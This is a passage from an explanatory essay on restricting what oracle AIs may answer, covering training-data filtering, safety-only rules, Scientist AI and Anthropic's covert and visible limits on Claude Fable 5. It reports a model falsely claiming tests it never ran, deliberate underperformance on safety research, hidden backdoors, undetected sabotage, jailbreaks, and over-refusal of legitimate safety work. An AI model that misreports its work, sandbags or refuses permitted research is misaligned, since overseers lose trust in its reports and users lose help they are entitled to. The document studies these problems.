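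An oracle that knew only cell biology would probably be little help in designing an AI system. Mathematics is much closer to AI design, and Sarma and Hay expect mathematical systems to become useful in building more general AI. They also warn that a larger AI might exploit flaws in a narrow oracle to manipulate its users.

Even an oracle that only judged theorems could answer questions about AI, because people can state questions about computer programs as theorems. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* discusses an imaginary oracle that can tell whether any statement is provable from the standard axioms for whole numbers. To find out whether a program will ever stop, you ask the oracle whether the axioms prove that the program stops after some number of steps.

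An engineer could use the same trick to extract a design with only yes-or-no questions. The engineer might first ask, "Is there a training program of exactly a million bits that, given this data and this much computation, produces a model that passes this test?" (The test would need more answers than a million bits could store, because otherwise the program might just contain them.) If the oracle says yes, the engineer asks whether there is such a program that begins with a 0. Each further answer settles one more bit, so after about a million questions the engineer has the whole program.

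A real oracle might be unable to settle such statements, since the shortest proof could be impossibly long. Its operators could also restrict it to theorems from a list that mathematicians had drawn up for their own purposes. But that list might well include faster methods of matrix multiplication, and Google has already used its AlphaEvolve system to speed up matrix multiplication in its own training runs.

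### Removing AI research from the training data

A more general oracle might be kept ignorant of AI. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes leaving machine learning research out of a model's training data, though for a different reason than the one behind a ban. The essay explains that a badly behaved model that knew how training worked, and how people would test it, could use this knowledge to deceive them. It also warns that removing papers on machine learning could make the model less capable overall, because they might improve its general reasoning, as computer code seems to.

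Experiments in other fields suggest that removing a subject from the training text can work well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They had another AI list suspicious terms from 15,231 scientific papers. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler version passed such documents to a classifier, which decided which to keep. Even the filtering that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

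O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the forbidden subject, where random guessing would score about 25%. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. In a harder version where the models could not compare the options, filtering cut the score from 36% to 24%, about the same as guessing. The average score on tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, falling from 56.1% to 55.5%.

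They also tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on relevant papers. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of protection could. But when a prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it. No protection they tested withstood further training combined with such passages.

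Anthropic has tried something similar with information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing and preserved the models' useful abilities.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) bears most directly on how removing one subject affects neighbouring ones. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from small language models while keeping biology. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents, so a mostly harmless page could stay. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they discarded whole documents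 instead, the figure was about 1/30. The model trained without the individual words and phrases scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than usual on biology, and no worse on other sciences.

Rathi and Radford found that their models could easily tell medical text from other text, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. They conclude that filtering does not allow fine control within the removed subject. Filtering therefore suits a ban on all of AI design better than a rule that permits some parts of it.

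Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, got a much weaker result with hacking. It removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company kept general coding skills but did not want an open model to extend the frontier of hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

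Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training on top. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased this later training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general data and to security exercises, and removed both, but most of the ability remained. One explanation is that Moonshot removed them late, when the model had already learned whatever K3 knew. The other is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming.

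AI design is probably more like hacking than virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training documents. Some knowledge of AI fits this description, such as the details of a particular architecture. But an AI engineer also relies on programming, statistics and the ability to learn from experiments, and a useful oracle would need all of these. A superintelligent oracle might also work out the missing facts for itself. For instance, the standard method for training a neural network is an application of the chain rule from first-year calculus. None of these experiments tested whether a model could rediscover a subject from related ones.

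The filtered knowledge would also be easier to put back. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to undoing their filter is the lack of good material, and note that the data and tests they borrowed for their experiments cost over $200,000 to make. But anyone who wanted to teach an oracle about AI could download thousands of papers for free, or paste a textbook into the question. Filtering is therefore useful mainly while the operators keep the oracle secure and intend to obey the ban.

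### Can AI design be cut away from other subjects?

The main objection to the ban is that AI design overlaps with too many other subjects. If the ban covers only questions that mention AI, answers about mathematics, statistics, chip design and neuroscience will still help people build AI. If it covers those subjects too, the oracle may no longer be worth having.

Questions about AI design do overlap with questions in other fields. A doctor might ask how to find the best dose of a drug with the fewest trials, and an engineer could use the same statistical method to tune a training run with the fewest experiments. A meteorologist might want a processor that forecasts the weather with half the electricity. Weather models rely on much the same arithmetic as neural networks, so the processor might suit both.

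The objection is strong for mathematics and statistics, but only fairly strong for neuroscience and weak for chip design. Refusing questions about statistics would be absurd, because almost every science depends on it. Refusing questions about the brain would deprive people with dementia or epilepsy of answers that could help them. An oracle that refused to design fast processors would give up one branch of engineering, but could still help with vaccines, crops and batteries.

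A ban can also be worthwhile even if the oracle's answers about mathematics and statistics still help people build better AI. Suppose a direct answer about AI design would have made methods ten times as efficient, while these indirect answers only make them twice as efficient. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year anyway, the direct answer would bring the agent forward by 1.14 years and the indirect answers by 0.34 years, so the ban would delay the agent by about ten months. These figures are invented, but indirect answers would probably help less than direct ones, because somebody has to notice that a result in statistics applies to AI and then make it work.

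It is harder to see what people could do with the time. Arbital raises this problem for the narrowest kind of oracle, which reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. According to Arbital, people might be able to build such a system safely, but it is unclear how they would use it "to save the world". If other developers are about to build dangerous agents, proofs of famous conjectures will not stop them. People also seldom know which theorem would help, since much of the work is finding the right statement to prove.

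*Provably safe systems* (2023) offers a possible reply. People can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, so they could use an AI's proofs to build systems they can trust. If nobody has proved that a system is secure, a malicious AI will very likely find a flaw in it. An oracle that proved theorems could therefore help secure the software that runs banks, hospitals and power stations, which would contribute to the early defences Drexler hoped for. This seems a real strategic use, and it need not involve any question about AI design.

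Proofs are only a partial answer, because a proof guarantees only what it states. Even if a program provably never reveals a password, an employee can still be tricked into revealing it. *Provably safe systems* also calls for proofs that particular designs for advanced AI are safe, and a complete ban on questions about AI design would rule these out. The ban would also prevent the operators from asking how to detect deception in a model or keep an agent under control, even if their competitors were already building agents.

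## The view that only questions about AI safety should be asked

A safety-only rule would keep the ban on questions about AI design but exempt those about AI safety.

If an oracle understands AI better than any human researcher, it may be the best source of help with making agents trustworthy. If careful operators refuse this help, their competitors can still ask other oracles for more capable agents, and nobody careful will have asked how to control those agents. There may also be little time for safety research. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) expect that once AI models can predict the outcome of difficult research, people will also use them to speed up capability research.

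*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition between AI developers, uses a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The "capability frontier" is how capable the best AI systems are, and the "safety range" is how capable a system can be with developers still able to handle it safely. If developers replace each generation of AI twice as fast, each has half as long to help with safety research. Supporters of a safety-only rule hope to widen the safety range while leaving the frontier roughly where it is.

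An answer can be worth having despite its side effects. Suppose an answer about safety also makes methods 20% more efficient, while effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. By the formula given earlier, the agent then arrives ln 1.2 / ln 7.5 years sooner, or about a month. If the answer saves safety researchers a year of work, the trade looks good. But both figures are hard to estimate before anyone has seen the answer.

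The gain for safety may also be smaller than supporters hope. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that safety is harder to measure than capability and may therefore be harder to speed up.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues designed their Scientist AI partly for safety research. A later paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gives a formal argument that it would be safe. The system would work in three steps:

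1. It records most of what it reads as claims. If a web page states that a drug is safe, the record is "this page claims that the drug is safe". Only things like direct measurements and proofs count as facts.
2. A "world model" proposes theories to explain the records, including theories about which claims are true.
3. An "inference machine", which is a neural network, estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories.

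The system gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the records well. In symbols, the probability of a theory *T* given the data *D* is

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ 2<sup>−ℓ(*T*)</sup> · P(*D* | *T*)

where ℓ(*T*) is the length of the theory in bits and P(*D* | *T*) is how probable the theory makes the data.

Suppose a laboratory has a model that passes every safety test. The model may be well behaved, or it may behave well only when it recognises a test. The theory of deception takes three more bits to state, which makes it one-eighth as likely at the outset, but it makes some odd passages in the model's reasoning 4 times as likely. If these are the only two theories, the odds are 2 to 1 that the model is well behaved, so the Scientist AI would put the probability of deception at one in three. A chatbot trained to please its users might give a more comforting answer.

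The Scientist AI could also suggest which experiment would best distinguish between the theories, and people would carry it out. In the conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio proposes that it block dangerous inputs to untrusted agents as well as the agents' dangerous actions.

The most ambitious use would be to ask whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is sure to be safe and, if so, how. Bengio and colleagues think people may need such an agent to defend themselves against a rogue one. They would rather ask a Scientist AI than an untrusted agent, because the agent might propose code with a back door that nobody can detect.

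### Could Scientist AI turn into an agent?

Bengio and colleagues (2025) consider several ways a question-answering AI might come to pursue goals. For example, a system rewarded for long-run accuracy could do better by making the world easier to predict. Their proposed Scientist AI would therefore learn from a fixed dataset and never be rewarded or penalized for the consequences of its answers. It would also keep no memory between questions.

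Some predictions come true because people read them. If either of two forecasts would come true once published, the system could choose between them. Its operators could avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, much as with a counterfactual oracle.

Contradictory questions cause a subtler problem. The probability of *Y* given *X* is P(*X* and *Y*) / P(*X*). If *X* is impossible, this is 0/0, so no answer is wrong and the system could choose one for the effects that answer would have. Bengio and colleagues would use a guardrail to reject such questions.

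A theory might also fit the data while containing a hidden agenda. But stating the agenda takes extra bits, and each bit halves the theory's initial probability, so even ten bits make it 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research. They also warn that asking the system for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of an agent. This is a problem because many useful questions about safety ask for a plan.

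The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues tries to bound the risk that training produces a dangerous system by accident. It groups all the systems that training could produce by how far their answers are from honest ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous system ≤ *C* · *R*

If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is a thousand, to use invented figures, the risk is at most one in a billion. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because a catastrophe would require many false assurances of safety that fit together, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a system for the effects of its answers. But it proves only the inequality and does not measure *R* or *C*. It also sets requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no algorithm for it.

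The bound does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the system. Misuse and agents are the main concern with questions about AI design, so even a perfect Scientist AI would need a rule about what people may ask it.

A critic on an online forum doubts that the plan would work. The critic expects systems that seek out information for themselves to outperform those that don't, as *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues, and says that nobody can learn causes just by observing. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to take it, and someone has to intervene to find out which. Another reader replied that a few simple assumptions help a lot, such as that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Since Bengio and colleagues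 would have people run the experiments that their system suggests, the objection seems more convincing as a point about how fast such a system could learn than about what it could learn.

### Asking a model to predict safety research

Hubinger and colleagues consider a different kind of oracle, a model that only predicts what text or images would appear in a given situation. Its operators would describe a situation in which people had done good safety research, and the model would predict what those people wrote.

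They tried a simple version with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. ("Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the start of the title, referring to a research group, the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. The report was vague, but the new title had changed whose work the model was predicting. Operators might ask a more powerful model what researchers will have published on a particular website by 2050.

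The danger is that the most likely author of the requested text may be an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, if operators ask for a full solution to alignment published next year, the model may predict that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate its readers.

Suppose human researchers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing a convincing solution within the year, and there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that a hostile AI publishes a convincing fake. If a convincing solution appears, there is a two in three chance that it is the fake. An accurate predictive model would therefore often produce the fake, even though it has no hostile aims of its own.

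Operators can lower this risk by asking only for work that people could plausibly have done without AI. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues recommend the approach for abilities at or slightly above the human level.

They also point out that other people could use the same model carelessly or for capability research. Asking a trained model a different question costs far less than training a new one, so a safety-only rule must apply to everyone with access to the model.

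### A safety method that made models more useful

People who accept that oracles could help with safety still disagree about whether the answers would help capability research just as much. The best-known historical case of safety research overlapping with capability research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly to teach a system goals that nobody could write down. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Engineers train a scoring model to predict those choices, then adjust the original model to give answers that score higher.

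Engineers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a mathematical result about this. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer *x* is

*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) · e<sup>*r*(*x*)/β</sup>

where *p*₀ is the original probability, *r* is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely, one scores 2 points higher and β is 1, the better answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The model gains no knowledge in this ideal case, but its users see its better answers far more often.

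Reinforcement learning from human feedback turned out to be very useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

If someone in 2016 had asked an oracle, "How can we teach a system a goal that we can't write down?", reviewers would probably have allowed it as a safety question. The answer would have been a method that helped turn language models into a mass product. But companies badly wanted models that followed instructions and might soon have found another method, so it is unclear how much this one sped up the arrival of capable AI.

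### Do safety and capability rise together?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether AI safety tests measure something other than capability. They ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into the single capability score that best captured the differences between models, accounting for about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' capability scores with their scores on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means both scores rank the models in the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

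| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around a model's restrictions | −31.4% |
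| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to tell apart from a capability test. Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety tests correlated this strongly. MT-Bench is one of them, because people tend to prefer answers from cleverer assistants.

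The way people measure a property can make a large difference. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, has two parts:

Brier score = E[(*a* − *c*)²] + E[*a*(1 − *a*)]

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence, *a* is the share of its answers that are right at that level of confidence, and E means the average. Lower scores are better. A model that is 50% confident and right half the time scores 0.25, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first part. Operators who want a safety answer should therefore ask how to make a model's confidence match its accuracy, not how to improve its Brier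 score.

These correlations do not directly show whether a safety method would make models more capable. A high correlation means more capable models tend to do better on the test anyway, so the oracle's help may be unnecessary. A low or negative correlation means ordinary progress will probably not solve the problem, but the solution might still be useful for something else. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models improve. By that standard, sycophancy is a better subject for an oracle than common misconceptions.

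In later work, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, though some of these relations were negative. Results on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were more clearly separate from capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for agents. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The test's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 with only nine models tested, which is a reason for caution about all correlations from small groups of models.

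Wang and colleagues also found large differences in safety between models of similar ability. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large scored 46.7% and 44.0% on a test of difficult science questions. But on a test of how well agents avoid carrying out harmful tasks, where 1 is best, Llama scored 0.78 and Mistral scored 0.24. This suggests developers can make a model much safer in some respects without making it much cleverer.

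### Six questions and what they give away

Averages over many tests aren't enough to decide whether to ask a particular question. The six questions below are in rough order of how much they would help a team that only wanted more capable AI.

1. "Is this model deceiving us?" The team would learn one fact about one model, and might release the model sooner if the answer was no. There is some risk if the team keeps retraining the model until the oracle finds no deception, because the result could be a model whose deception the oracle cannot see.
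2. "Which prompts would make this model explain how to build a weapon?" The team would learn little about making models cleverer. A criminal would learn more, so the operators would have to keep the answer secret.
3. "How large must a model be before it can copy itself to other computers?" The team would get a forecast of what a larger model can do, which could help it decide whether to pay for one. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey on priorities for AI safety research, one expert worried that advances in dual-use capabilities could cancel out the benefits of such forecasting.
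4. "How can we find a model's goals in its internal workings?" The team could use the same method to diagnose failures in many models.
5. "How can people judge an AI's work when it is too hard for them to check?" The team could use the answer to train models on tasks that no human can mark. Ren and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly use the name of this field, "scalable oversight", for methods that improve performance in mathematics.
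6. "How should an agent's memory be built so that it can be audited?" The team could use nearly the whole answer. An agent that works for weeks has to store and find a great deal of information, and the team could copy the design and leave out the audit.

Answers about a single system reveal less than methods that work for many systems, so operators can sometimes improve a question by narrowing it to their own system. Instead of asking how to build a memory, they could ask, "Which changes to our agent's present memory should we record so that an auditor can work out why it acted?" The answer would give the auditor most of what they need but be much less useful to the capability team.

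The questions about forecasting, internal workings and difficult work are harder to improve because safety researchers want the general method itself. The possibility of reuse also discourages cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that rival countries may hesitate to work together on safety because they fear it would also advance AI capabilities.

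### Can anyone trust a design from an oracle?

Even if a safe design helped nobody else, its users would need to know that it was safe. An oracle with hidden goals could supply an agent that shared them, and even an oracle without such goals could be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the same model with fewer restrictions) includes cases in which Mythos 5 reported that it had tested its work from end to end when it had not, and announced a security problem based on a test it never ran.

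Proofs are easy to check, and so are the prime factors of an enormous number, an example Hubinger and colleagues use. But they add that for some problems, checking an answer may be harder than producing one. Determining whether an agent is safe may be one of those problems. If an agent behaves dangerously in 1 of every 100,000 situations, it has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 random tests. An agent with a back door triggered only by a secret phrase would almost certainly pass them all.

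Reading the work closely may not be enough either. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers did little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety research from honest work.

One reply is to require the AI to give reasons for its answers. The Scientist AI would support its answers with statements in ordinary language and give a probability for each, so people could question any step. This would make deception harder, but Bengio and colleagues (2026) concede that the system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and these would not appear in its explanations.

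Operators could also trust warnings more than reassurance. Hubinger and colleagues think we should not trust a model's prediction that the world will look wonderful after someone releases a powerful AI, but can probably trust a prediction of ruin. A hostile oracle might give a false warning to get rid of a safe competitor, but the resulting delay would usually do much less damage than a false assurance.

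This suggests a division of labour in which people design the agent and the oracle looks for flaws. A flaw is often easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. A hostile oracle could withhold the worst flaws, but its operators would be no worse off than without it, as long as they did not assume that a design was safe because the oracle reported no flaws. However, if no human has a workable design for a safe agent, the oracle's criticism cannot provide one, and people must either take a design from the oracle or go without.

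### Models that decline to help with safety research

A safety-only rule can also fail when the oracle refuses questions it should answer, because legitimate safety research can look like misconduct. For example, someone testing a lie detector for AI may first need to train a model to lie.

Desai and colleagues found that models that are better at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A model trained to be strict about AI design might therefore turn away many safety researchers.

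Anthropic runs targeted tests of whether its Claude models refuse to help with AI safety research, behave dishonestly or act recklessly. It also limits their help with building frontier language models, saying the models could speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. These limits are narrower than a safety-only rule would require, and the company expects them to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

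A model could also accept a task and do it badly on purpose. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tests for this. The model works as a research assistant inside an imaginary AI company. In some versions the research is about safety, and in others it has an ordinary aim, such as making a model better at mathematics. The testers also vary whether the model is threatened with replacement. Other AI models grade the work using descriptions of good work, poor work and likely forms of sabotage. The testers can then compare the versions to see whether the model treats safety research differently.

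An open refusal is the less harmful of these two failures, because the researcher knows about it and can reword the question or use another model. If the model quietly does poor work, the researcher may rely on that work for months.

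## The view that answers should go only to trusted developers

Under a safety-only rule, an oracle's operators allow or refuse a question based on its subject, whoever asks it. They could instead decide based on who would get the answer. A developer that keeps powerful AI under control could then ask anything about AI design, while everyone else would get a weaker answer or none.

The main argument for giving answers only to trusted developers is that the same answer is far more dangerous when some developers have it than when others do. With a cheaper training method, a careful developer might train a model and test it for months, while a careless one might release its model the same week. The oracle's operators would also no longer have to separate answers about safety from answers about capability. If a method for finding a model's goals also makes models more capable, it does less harm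 when only careful people have it.

Misuse is less likely when fewer developers get an answer and when those developers are more trustworthy. In the earlier example, 20 developers each had a 5% chance of misusing an answer, so the chance that at least one would do so was 64%. If only three of them got the answer, the chance would be 14%. If the operators could find three developers with a 1% chance each, it would be 3%.

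Withholding an answer from other developers can also give a careful developer a lead. Suppose all developers start level and the answer lets a developer build the agent 1.14 years sooner, as a tenfold gain in efficiency did in an earlier example. They stay level if they all get the answer, but if only the careful developer gets it, that developer has 1.14 years to test its agent, fix the faults and prepare defences before a less careful company has anything comparable. But the careful developer can still build the agent 1.14 years sooner than it could have without the answer, so the lead makes people safer only if the developer uses it for safety work.

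### Anthropic's reasons for treating developers differently

In section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed three ways it might be speeding up other developers. They might train their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic's terms forbid. They might learn Anthropic's methods from leaks or by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success and large orders for computing power might bring more investment and chips to the whole industry. Anthropic concluded that even if it kept the direct risks of its own models low, it might be helping others build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards.

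Anthropic was not sure that faster progress is harmful overall, and gave arguments on both sides in a footnote. Faster progress leaves less time to study AI systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. It also leaves less time to improve safety practices, and less time for the rest of the world to adapt or pass laws. But it may preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. Very advanced AI may also be safer if it arrives before hardware is as plentiful as it could be, and while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thought were less likely than some others to produce dangerous goals.

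Only the argument about democracies clearly favours trusted access, because their lead depends on which developers speed up. If today's methods and scarcer hardware make it safer for advanced AI to arrive early, that is a reason to help all developers. And if progress at the frontier leaves too little time for research and regulation, it does so no matter which company makes it.

The case for letting a careful developer go ahead therefore needs a further argument, and Anthropic offers one in the next section of the report. A company at the frontier can develop safety practices on the most capable models, make them cheaper, and pass them on to other developers. It can also show governments that the practices are realistic enough to require by law. Anthropic argues that a company without frontier models could only theorise about how to make such practices work. This is plausible for a test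 for deception, for example, which may work on a weak model but fail on a strong one. But the benefit depends on whether competitors adopt the practices, and the company has to stay competitive in the meantime.

### How Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5

None of the three routes in the Risk Report involves a customer asking Claude how to build a better model. By June, Anthropic thought its models were good enough at AI research for such questions to matter too. The limits it placed on Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, cover frontier development, meaning work on the most capable language models. The company's terms already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, but Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms. Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed commentary on the release, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the company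 later named foreign adversaries as its main target. Terms of service and account bans are almost useless against them.

At first the limits were invisible. If someone asked Fable 5 about a restricted subject in biology or cybersecurity, they saw a notice that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had taken over. If they asked about frontier development, Fable 5 itself answered, but less well than it could have. Willison quotes the three methods that Anthropic named:

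- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity as it works, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a light form of retraining that adjusts a small number of parameters and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

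Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still be large. The limits would affect roughly 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all requests, and about 3% if they sent 1%.

The policy appeared in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best models for his work without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought that "secret sabotage" gave support to people who regard AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

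Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. Since then, flagged requests about frontier development have visibly fallen back to an Opus model, as flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity do. Anthropic's own apps make the switch automatically and show the user which model answered. By default, developers who connect their software directly to Claude get a refusal with a reason, but they can choose to have a fallback model answer instead.

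### Why Anthropic hid the limits

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible limit, because each notice shows them whether a request crossed it. A visible limit therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden limit can be targeted more narrowly, so Anthropic was able to release the model quickly and expected very few false alarms.

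A broader limit causes so many false alarms because the forbidden requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 requests in every million seek help with a competing frontier model. A narrow, hidden classifier might flag 300 requests, of which 270 are genuine cases and 30 are harmless. A visible classifier might have to flag 3,000. Even if it caught all 300 genuine cases, the other 2,700 flagged requests would be harmless, so nearly all the additional people affected would have done nothing wrong.

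Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but thinks the decision was a serious mistake. Hidden limits on 0.03% of requests may lead people to worry about 3% of them, and to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. He thinks a visible fallback would be less disruptive even if it were triggered ten times as often, across ten times as many organisations, because users would still get an answer from a good model and would know which model wrote it.

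Weakened answers can lead to false conclusions as well as suspicion. If a researcher asks Fable 5 to program a new training method and gets a deliberately weakened version that performs badly, the researcher may conclude that the idea is wrong and publish that result. An outside group measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research would have a similar problem, because its tests would measure the limit along with the model's ability.

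Mowshowitz points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs without telling users, for example to keep its models from writing sexual or violent text. Users can see what is missing when a story is tamer than they wanted, but they may have no way to tell when the code they get for a training run is slightly worse than it could have been.

A hidden limit would also slow a dangerous rival more than an open refusal would, an advantage that Anthropic did not mention in its apology. A rival who is openly refused can turn to another source at once, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may waste weeks on it. But operators would also be giving weakened answers to any harmless user they flagged by mistake.

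### How often the safeguards catch harmless requests

Anthropic warned that visible limits would bring more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. The company had already acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that its visible safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

One of the harmless requests came from Mowshowitz, who could not ask Fable 5 about its own system card. He had to use Opus 4.8 instead, and he thought it did a fine job. The card covers biological weapons, hacking and AI research at length, so it could have set off any of several classifiers.

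The system card gives a larger example from Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of 89 realistic coding tasks. Fable 5 triggered a safeguard in 20.9% of its attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. Anthropic published these results while the limit on frontier development was still hidden and caused no fallbacks, so other safeguards were almost certainly responsible. Some of the tasks may have been ones that Anthropic meant to block, but a fifth is a large share for a general coding test.

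False alarms increased before they declined. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the United States imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's restrictions. The models returned around July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* that this classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

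Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch. The new model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

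These figures cover other subjects, or all subjects together, so they don't give the false-alarm rate for frontier development. But they do suggest what to expect when a company has to guard a model from its first day. Anthropic set broad limits, annoyed many legitimate users and then relaxed some of them. An 85% cut within two months suggests that the original biology limit was much broader than necessary, though it may also mean that Anthropic decided to accept more risk.

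An oracle's operators would probably face a similar period of adjustment. Broad restrictions are easier to defend for an oracle, since its operators can later answer a question they wrongly refused but can't take back an answer they have released.

### Concerns about the model's welfare

Anthropic also considered whether the hidden limits might harm the model. Some people think AI systems may have experiences or interests that matter morally, and the company tests its models for signs of distress. Section 7.6 of its system card records two concerns.

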